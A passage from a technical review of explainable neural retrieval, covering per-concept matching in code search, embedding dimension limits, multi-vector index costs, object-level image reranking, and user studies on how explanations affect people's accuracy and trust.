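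A score for each concept also helps when people type things they don't strictly need. Suppose the correct code has cosines of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30 for three concepts, and a wrong candidate has 0.70, 0.75 and 0.70. The wrong candidate has the higher average, 0.72 to 0.68. If the programmer sees that the third concept is unimportant and removes it, the correct code leads by 0.88 to 0.73. With only one similarity score per candidate, the programmer wouldn't know which phrase to remove.

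### Accuracy with a handful of matches

Swanson and colleagues provide a cleaner test of how much retrieval accuracy is lost by keeping explanations short, because their transport and attention models use the same text encoder and neither has labelled alignments. The table shows precision at 1, the percentage of queries whose first result is correct, with the average number of matched sentence pairs in brackets.

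| Model | Forum posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 88.0 (23) | 96.3 (637) |
| Sparse attention | 88.3 (19) | 97.1 (330) |
| Plain transport | 86.1 (8) | 97.2 (48) |
| One-to-one transport | 83.9 (4) | 96.8 (19) |
| Transport with optional matches | 81.8 (3) | 94.1 (19) |
| Exact-$k$ transport | 87.8 (2) | 96.6 (6) |

With exactly six matched pairs, the news model scores only 0.5 points lower than a model that uses 330. On forum posts, the model limited to two pairs beats the other transport models, which use more. The version with optional matches did worst on both datasets, so using fewer matches doesn't always work this well. Which matches a model allows seems to matter more than how many it uses.

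The computational overhead is larger. Training the transport model took 3.3 times as long as training with attention. The trained model took 8.0 milliseconds to encode and match one pair of forum posts. At that speed, processing 1,000 candidates one at a time would take eight seconds, so this kind of matching suits a short list better than a whole collection.

### The limits of a single embedding

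Matching by parts might also allow some rankings that a single embedding can't represent. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions embeddings need if, for every set of $k$ documents out of $n$, some query is to retrieve exactly that set. They required all embeddings to be unit vectors and each document in the set to outscore every document outside it by at least $2\gamma$.

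The proof compares the queries for two different sets. One set contains a document $i$ that the other lacks, and the other contains a document $j$ that the first lacks. The first query has to prefer $i$ to $j$ by $2\gamma$, and the second has to prefer $j$ to $i$ by as much, which is possible only if the two queries are at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around all the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius $1+\gamma$. In $d$ dimensions, the large ball has $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ times the volume of a small one, so

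$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac1\gamma\right)^d,\qquad d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

For a million documents and a gap of 0.2 between scores, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions to retrieve every possible pair of documents, 425 to retrieve every set of 100, and 3,296 to retrieve every set of 1,000. The longest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

These are lower limits, and in practice embeddings need more dimensions. Weller and colleagues also fitted the embeddings directly to the right answers as free numbers, which no real model could do. Even then, retrieving every pair among 100 documents took about 18 dimensions, while the formula requires only 4. By extrapolation, 512 dimensions would be enough for every pair among 500,000 documents. A collection the size of CoSQA+ is far smaller, so the number of dimensions would hardly restrict a programmer who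 wants one or two correct snippets, but it could restrict someone who wants all the documents that meet some unusual combination of conditions.

To test real models, Weller and colleagues created LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short texts about what people like and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?". Each query has two correct answers, and together the queries cover nearly every pair of the same 46 people. Leading single-vector models struggled to find even 20% of the correct answers among their top 100 results. A late-interaction model did much better, and BM25 was almost perfect. But BM25 matches exact words, and its score fell by 89% in a 46-document version with synonyms, leaving it below most single-vector models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 texts and all the queries at once, answered every query correctly.

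A retriever can fail because it never learned to place the query correctly, even when a correct place exists, so failure on LIMIT doesn't prove that the embeddings were too short. In the LIMIT study, 12 freely chosen dimensions were enough for the 46-document version, yet models with thousands of dimensions failed on it. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two later studies that found geometry was not the main difficulty. It also reports that, on realistic benchmarks, single-vector retrievers perform far below what their document embeddings would allow.

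In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence for a real difference. They consider queries with $m$ requirements, each of which a document can satisfy in any of $L$ ways. To rank every correct document above every wrong one in the hardest cases, a single embedding must grow exponentially with $m$, while a set of embeddings only has to grow in proportion to $m^6$.

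Their proof uses the average of the best matches, the same rule as XSearch. Each satisfied requirement contributes the same similarity, $1/\sqrt L$, and each unsatisfied one contributes 0. A document that meets every requirement therefore scores

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt L}$$

and a document that fails at least one scores at most

$$\frac{m-1}{m\sqrt L}$$

An average can enforce every requirement if all satisfied requirements get the same similarity score. XSearch's training doesn't ensure this, so one excellent match can make up for a missing concept.

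The theorem is about growth, and its construction is impractical to build. With only two requirements, it already gives each document about 770 million vectors. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also created a practical benchmark, ANDOR, with 50,000 invented products. Each test query lists seven to nine properties, such as a color that may be black, cream, brown or purple. All of them are mandatory, so strict matching is right by definition. Exactly two products satisfy every property, and many others fail just one.

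The most informative test used Jina Embeddings v4, which can represent a text with one embedding or with one per token. After fine-tuning on ANDOR-style queries, the token version found about twice as many correct products in its top two results as the single-embedding version, and 62% more in its top 100. Both versions use the same network and training data, so differences in these can't explain the gap. But the token version also stores more: at 128 numbers per token, a 150-token description takes 19,200 numbers, compared with 2,048 for the single embedding. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from matching individual tokens and how much from the larger representation.

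Handa and colleagues' results suggest that matching several embeddings can be more accurate than matching one, even if nobody can say what each embedding represents. Their model, FLINT, compresses each query and each document into 32 embeddings, none of which corresponds to a particular word. With the same type of encoder, it averaged 0.530 on the 12 search tasks, almost the same as the 0.534 of the model with one embedding per token. On CRUMB, a benchmark of complex queries with several conditions, FLINT scored 0.205, compared with 0.184 for the token-level model and 0.158 for the single-vector model.

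### Storage and speed

XSearch takes 0.03 seconds per query, compared with 0.01 for GraphCodeBERT and 0.10 for the Qwen model. It uses 2.3 GB of graphics memory, slightly more than GraphCodeBERT's 2.1 and far less than Qwen's 28.5. Liu and colleagues argue that encoding accounts for most of the computation, so XSearch requires about as much as a standard single-vector retriever. But their formula includes encoding the whole collection for every query, which a real system would do in advance.

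Most of the remaining work is matching. With two concepts and 12 lines of code, XSearch computes 24 cosines per snippet, while a single-vector retriever computes one. XSearch's disadvantage could therefore grow well beyond a factor of three in a large collection, unless an index rules out most snippets first. XSearch also needs more storage. If it kept an embedding of 768 two-byte numbers for each of 12 lines, CoSQA+'s snippets would take about 950 MB instead of 79 MB.

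Models that keep one embedding per token can need an index much larger than the text. *CrossQ* (2026) calculates the size for MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages and about 530 million tokens. At 128 two-byte numbers per token, the embeddings take 135.8 GB, while one uncompressed embedding of 768 such numbers per passage would take 13.6 GB. CrossQ compresses each token's embedding to four bytes, which reduces the index to 2.2 GB.

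Storage depends as much on the length of the embeddings as on their number. *DiffRetriever* (2026) describes a retriever based on a large language model that needs 54 GiB for MS MARCO with one embedding per passage and 213 GiB with four. Those four long embeddings take more space than the 60 short ones that an average passage has in the uncompressed token index.

Images of document pages take more space to index than short passages. *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026), from IBM, describes a model that produces a single embedding and about 600 short ones for each page. Together, the short ones take about 100 times as much space as the single one, or roughly 150 GB for a million pages. To avoid searching all of them, IBM's researchers use the single embeddings to select a short list of pages, then reorder it with the short embeddings. This came within 0.001 of the NDCG of a full search and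 added about 1.5 milliseconds per query. A system can also store only the single embeddings and page images, and recompute the short embeddings for the top ten pages, which takes 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per query. A code search tool could likewise compute alignments only for the candidates a programmer might look at.

Speed depends heavily on the collection and the query. Handa and colleagues compared FLINT with ColBERTv2, a compressed successor to ColBERT. On 3,600 documents with short queries, ColBERTv2 took 15 milliseconds per query and FLINT took 13. On 6.4 million documents with long queries, ColBERTv2 took 775 milliseconds and FLINT took 26. FLINT's index was also 5 to 9 times smaller than those of the token-level models.

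These savings can weaken the explanation. ColBERTv2 can show which word in the document best matches each word in the query. FLINT can only show that one mixture of the whole query matched one mixture of the whole document, which leaves nothing to highlight. Clustering preserves some detail. It replaces similar tokens with their average, but a tool could still highlight all the tokens in a cluster. IBM's model keeps 98.8% of its quality with 128 clusters per page, and Qin, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Vector Index Compression in Any Modality*, report that a clustered index can match or even outperform the full one. CrossQ's method preserves the most detail because it shortens the embeddings but keeps one for every token. A designer who wants the matches to serve as explanations should therefore try to store each embedding in fewer bytes before reducing the number of embeddings.

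### Reranking images by their objects

Images pose the same problem as queries with several requirements. A single embedding of a picture may represent red, blue, a sphere and a cube without preserving which object is red. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering*, using CLEVR-HOPE, a dataset of computer-generated scenes. CLIP's text embedding of a single object, such as "large red rubber sphere", retrieved the right attributes almost perfectly. But when they averaged the embeddings of all the objects in a query, only 9.4% of queries had the right image in the top ten, compared with 23.0% for an ordinary CLIP search.

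Their remedy is to let CLIP choose a short list and then compare the query and each candidate as sets of objects. The comparison uses a form of optimal transport that minimizes

$$(1-\beta)\sum_{j,l}D_{jl}T_{jl}+\beta\sum_{j,j',l,l'}\left(D^Q_{jj'}-D^C_{ll'}\right)^2T_{jl}T_{j'l'}$$

Here $T$ is the transport plan, and $D_{jl}$ is the cost of matching query object $j$ with candidate object $l$. $D^Q$ contains the distances among the query's objects, and $D^C$ contains those among the candidate's. The first sum favors matching similar objects, the second favors preserving the relations between them, and the constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two sums.

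On CLEVR-HOPE, the right image came first for 68.2% of queries, up from 5.0% with CLIP alone. However, Prakash and colleagues took the candidates' objects from the scene annotations they had also used to write the queries, rather than from the images, and embedded both objects and queries as text. For the right image, the method thus compares a phrase such as "large red rubber sphere" with itself. That would explain why the right image either came first or missed the top ten. The result therefore shows what alignment could achieve with a perfect list of the objects in every image, rather than with images alone.

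The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The right image was in the top ten for 68.2% of queries in the main results, but for 52.1% in the appendix. In the appendix, the short list of 50 images contained the right one for 52.2% of queries, and a list of 100 contained it for 66.9%, so reaching 68.2% would require a list of more than 100 images. Prakash and colleagues repeated three of their other experiments with a second model, SigLIP, but its recall figures before reranking are identical to CLIP's on all three datasets, which suggests a copying error.

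Simple one-to-one matching of objects worked better than transport. On Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, it put the right image first for 72.5% of queries, compared with 24.9% for transport and 9.1% for CLIP alone. On Urban1K, which has long captions of city scenes, the figures were 78.4%, 56.3% and 42.8%. Prakash and colleagues conclude that, in difficult cases, accurate matches between individual objects matter more than the relations between those objects. The relations may add little because $D^Q$ and $D^C$ measure how similar the objects' descriptions are, not where the objects are in the picture. If every object matches its counterpart exactly, those distances automatically agree.

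A practical system would have to find the objects in images on its own. Object detectors make mistakes, including the one Shi and colleagues used for their concept model, and no matching rule could correct those mistakes afterwards.

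## Whether explanations help people judge results

Suppose a ranker puts candidate A first for the dictionary query because A's comment contains the word "overwrite". With a good explanation, a programmer could predict that ranking, choose B anyway, and trust the ranker less. Predicting the model's ranking, judging the result and trusting the model are separate outcomes, and a study of one provides little evidence about the other two.

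### Choosing the right code

Liu and colleagues tested whether XSearch's explanations help people choose the right result. They recruited 20 people from four universities, from undergraduates to research staff, and formed ten pairs with similar backgrounds. One member of each pair saw only the code, while the other also saw the concepts XSearch had highlighted in the query and the lines it had matched to them. Everyone did the same 20 tasks, each with a Python query from CodeSearchNet and five candidates, which were the right result and the four wrong results that GraphCodeBERT ranked highest.

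The group with explanations chose correctly in 80.0% of tasks, compared with 69.5% for the control group (p = 0.030), or about two more correct answers per person. It also took 38% less time, 30 minutes instead of 48 (p = 0.019).

Liu and colleagues break these results down by experience without giving the number of people at each level, but the averages reveal it. Only one split of ten people fits each group's overall accuracy:

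$$\frac{6\times 75+1\times 45+3\times 66.67}{10}=69.5,\qquad \frac{4\times 76.25+1\times 85+5\times 82}{10}=80.0$$

The same splits also reproduce the average times.

| Experience | People, control | People, with explanations | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, with explanations | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 6 | 4 | 75.0% | 76.25% | 23% |
| Intermediate | 1 | 1 | 45.0% | 85.0% | 61% |
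| Expert | 3 | 5 | 66.7% | 82.0% | 44.5% |

Liu and colleagues emphasize a "leveling up" effect, in which intermediate users with explanations beat the control group's experts, but this compares only one person with another. Without those two people, the overall gain falls from 10.5 points to 7.2. Novices worked faster with explanations but were hardly more accurate. The control group's experts did worse than its novices, so either the groups are too small for such comparisons or experience matters little here.

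The two groups also differ in experience, although Liu and colleagues describe them as having the same distribution. If the group with explanations had the control group's mix, its accuracy would be

$$0.6\times 76.25+0.1\times 85+0.3\times 82=78.9$$

which still leaves a gain of about 9 points, and a time saving of 34%. The imbalance therefore explains little of the result. Liu and colleagues used a test for unrelated groups even though they had matched the participants in pairs, but this usually makes a test more cautious.

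A more serious limitation is that the control group saw no explanations. The study can't show that built-in explanations help more than post-hoc ones, because nobody saw a post-hoc one. The wrong candidates also came from GraphCodeBERT's ranking, so XSearch's matches annotated another model's results. Any tool that highlighted the same lines would have had the same effect, whether or not it used them to compute a score.

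The study does support the claim that highlighting helps people notice a missing requirement. In interviews, members of the control group said they had often chosen code that shared words with the query but lacked the essential logic. However, every task had a right answer among its five candidates, so participants never had to reject them all, as programmers sometimes must. The queries also came from the dataset XSearch was trained on, where its matches are probably best.

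### Predicting the ranker

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test whether people can predict a model's output. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the explanation for one input and predict the output for an altered one. A programmer who rewords a query needs to do the counterfactual kind, but the user studies of RankSHAP and of Park and colleagues' feature lists test only forward simulation.

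For *RankSHAP*, Chowdhury and colleagues gave 30 people ten sets of five short passages each, without the query. A bar chart showed the word weights from one of five methods. Participants ranked the passages by importance and guessed the query. The table shows how closely their order matched the BERT ranker's, and how similar their guesses were to the real query, as scored by GPT-4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

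| Source of the weights | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order | Similarity of guessed query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 | 61.5% | 0.30 |
| EXS | 0.43 | 71.5% | 0.48 |
| RankLIME | 0.47 | 73.5% | 0.52 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.52 | 76% | 0.58 |
| RankSHAP | 0.56 | 78% | 0.69 |

Real weights clearly helped more than random ones. The lead over RankingSHAP is much less certain, since it amounts to one more correct pair in every five lists, and Chowdhury and colleagues give no significance test for it. They report a 19.1% improvement over the strongest competitor, but that is the improvement over RankLIME. The improvement over RankingSHAP, from 0.52 to 0.56, is only 8%.

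Every participant saw weights, and random weights may be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with image classifiers in which people predicted the model's behavior less accurately with uninformative explanations than with no explanation. Some of the gap between 0.23 and 0.56 may therefore exist because random weights hurt participants' performance. The task also measures only agreement with BERT's ranking, so if BERT had ordered the passages badly, a participant who ordered them well would have scored lower.

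Park and colleagues, who had broken down the embeddings of the single-vector retriever SimLM into named features, asked six graduate students in machine learning to predict how it ranked passages. For each of 600 pairs of passages, a student saw the query, both passages, and their features with activations, then chose the passage they thought SimLM had ranked higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

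| Pair | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Two relevant passages, both in SimLM's top 1,000 | 90.3% |
| Two relevant passages, only one in the top 1,000 | 93.8% |
| An irrelevant passage in the top 1,000 and a relevant one outside it | 92.1% |

Many of these pairs were probably easy. Park and colleagues drew them at random, so few are likely to have ranked close together, and in two of the three groups one passage wasn't in the top 1,000 out of 8.8 million. A programmer usually has to understand a much closer decision, such as why one passage came first and another second.

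The third group is the best evidence that the features helped, because a student who picked the more relevant passage would have been wrong. But the students may not have needed the features' names. The display highlighted every feature that a passage shared with the query and showed its activation. In one published example, a question about the weather in Jamaica strongly activates a feature for warm, humid climates. One passage activates the same feature at 3.65 and the other at 9.29. A student could pick the second passage by comparing these numbers, even if the feature had the wrong name.

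Another task by Park and colleagues does depend on the names. The students saw the features of one passage and had to find that passage among ten, which they did 94.3% of the time. The names must therefore convey a passage's subject fairly well. But the other nine passages were random, so knowing the subject was usually enough to find the right one. In one case, the features mentioned foreheads and medical treatment, and the alternatives included passages about volcanoes, pizza and the city of San Jose.

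Neither task had a condition without features. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends testing people without explanations first, to find out what an explanation could add. For Park and colleagues' pairs, that would mean showing the students only the query and the passages. If they were right 80% of the time under that condition, the features would have added only about 10 points.

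### Built-in and post-hoc explanations side by side

Direct comparisons of built-in explanations with those computed after the prediction are hard to find, even among studies from 2025 and 2026, and none of the retrieval studies above makes one. The closest is *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a study of image classifiers with 950 participants in 19 experiments. It compares GradCAM, which computes a heat map after the prediction, with three built-in designs. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image, ProtoPNet adds up similarities to stored image patches, and ProtoTree uses such patches in a decision tree.

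In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the right class. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations. The table gives the results for bird species. Its last row covers only images the model classified correctly, and guessing would score 25% there.

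| | GradCAM (post-hoc) | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct predictions | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Accepted wrong predictions | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the right class out of four | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

With right and wrong predictions weighted equally, people judged 53% of single predictions correctly with GradCAM, 59% with BagNet, 60% with ProtoPNet and 52% with ProtoTree. Two of the built-in designs had a small advantage in this task, but GradCAM was far ahead in the other task. With photographs of everyday objects, BagNet did worse than GradCAM, at 51% against 58%. There is no evidence here that people generally judge predictions better when the explanation is built in.

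BagNet also shows that people can fail to use an exact explanation. It predicts the class whose heat map has the highest total, so people could work out the prediction from the four heat maps alone. Yet participants identified BagNet's prediction only 50% of the time when it was correct and 30% when it was wrong. With GradCAM, whose heat maps don't determine the prediction, the figures were 69% and 54%. People can't easily add up colours by eye. A list of three cosines would be much easier to use, if the interface displays the numbers.

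The comparison isn't entirely fair to the built-in designs. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the models' activation values and sorted the stored patches by class, although many such models don't decide that way. Each method also had its own classifier, so the results can't isolate the effect of building in the explanation.

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) studied a design closer to XSearch. Its two classifiers compare an image with 50 similar training images, rank these by the five best-matching pairs of patches, and choose the most common class among the top 20. In total, 709 people judged whether predictions were right, and half of the predictions were wrong. Some participants saw the training images with the matching patches marked, some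 saw the same images unmarked, and others used an ordinary classifier that offered no explanation.

| Explanation | Everyday objects | Bird species |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary classifier) | 81.6% | 65.5% |
| First matching model, marks hidden | 77.7% | 64.1% |
| First matching model, marks shown | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| Second matching model, marks hidden | 77.6% | 65.7% |
| Second matching model, marks shown | 77.2% | 69.7% |

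For birds, the marks raised accuracy by about 4 points, and both differences were statistically significant. For everyday objects, they made no clear difference. Matches may help most when people don't already know what to look for, which would also apply to unfamiliar code. The participants without explanations did best on everyday objects, but they judged a different classifier's predictions on different images, so this doesn't prove that the explanations did harm.

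Part of the gain on birds came from greater caution. Participants who saw the second model's matches rejected 53% of its wrong predictions, while those with the ordinary classifier rejected 41%. But they also accepted fewer of the correct ones, 86% compared with 90%. The net effect depends on how often the model is wrong. The extra caution improves participants' overall accuracy if half the predictions are wrong, but reduces it if 95% are correct, because the additional correct predictions they reject then outnumber the additional wrong ones.

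A fair test for code search would show everyone the same candidates in XSearch's ranked order. One group would see XSearch's own matches, another post-hoc highlights for the same ranking, and a third neither. Some tasks should have no correct candidate, and some should include a line that XSearch matched wrongly.

### Trusting the model

People often accept wrong predictions that come with an explanation. In HIVE, participants accepted more than half of the wrong bird predictions with every method. Even so, they said they would give up the explanations only for a model that was about 6% more accurate in low-risk uses and 11% more accurate in high-risk ones. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) also reports that explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on a model even when it was wrong.

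A warning sign in an explanation doesn't necessarily reduce trust. In an experiment in *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants didn't seem to care whether a concept-based explanation suggested that an image model had used the background of the scene.

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested whether trust depends more on an explanation's faithfulness or on its plausibility. In the study, 22 computer science students and 22 doctors rated invented image classifiers, all supposedly 97% accurate, on a scale from -2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). Each explanation had a very high or very low faithfulness score and a heat map that highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant one.

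The doctors were experts on chest X-rays but laypeople on the sexes of monarch butterflies, and the students were laypeople on X-rays. The table shows how much each difference between explanations raised the average answer. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Difference between explanations | Doctors, X-rays | Doctors, butterflies | Students, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible instead of implausible, both faithful | 1.81* | -0.10 | 0.23 |
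| Plausible instead of implausible, both unfaithful | 1.11* | 0.25 | 0 |
| Faithful instead of unfaithful, both plausible | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Faithful instead of unfaithful, both implausible | 0.11 | 0.80* | 0.09 |

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on plausibility and laypeople on faithfulness. The claim about experts is well supported, because students they taught to tell the butterflies apart behaved much like the doctors looking at X-rays. The claim about laypeople is based on one significant result out of four, and students looking at X-rays hardly reacted to the faithfulness score.

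The analysis also has problems. Han and colleagues give 0.0001 as the significance threshold after correcting for 36 tests, but 0.05/36 is 0.0014, which matches their asterisks. They say they kept only laypeople who had misclassified all four images. But the X-ray averages fit a group of 22, which would mean that every student got every image wrong, so the filter probably worked differently.

The experts' reliance on plausibility was sometimes justified. If a faithful heat map highlights the wrong part of the lung, the classifier is using the wrong evidence, and a doctor should reject it. But in the table's second row, both heat maps are unfaithful, so neither shows what the classifier used. The doctors' answers still differed by 1.11 points depending on which heat map looked better, which was a mistake. One doctor wrote that seeing the right heat map was "more important than any F value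 stats", meaning the faithfulness score.

Programmers reading search results are in a similar position to these doctors. They can tell whether a highlighted line looks relevant, but they don't usually get a faithfulness score. A plausible highlight could therefore raise their trust in XSearch even if the high cosine similarity came mostly from a function's name.
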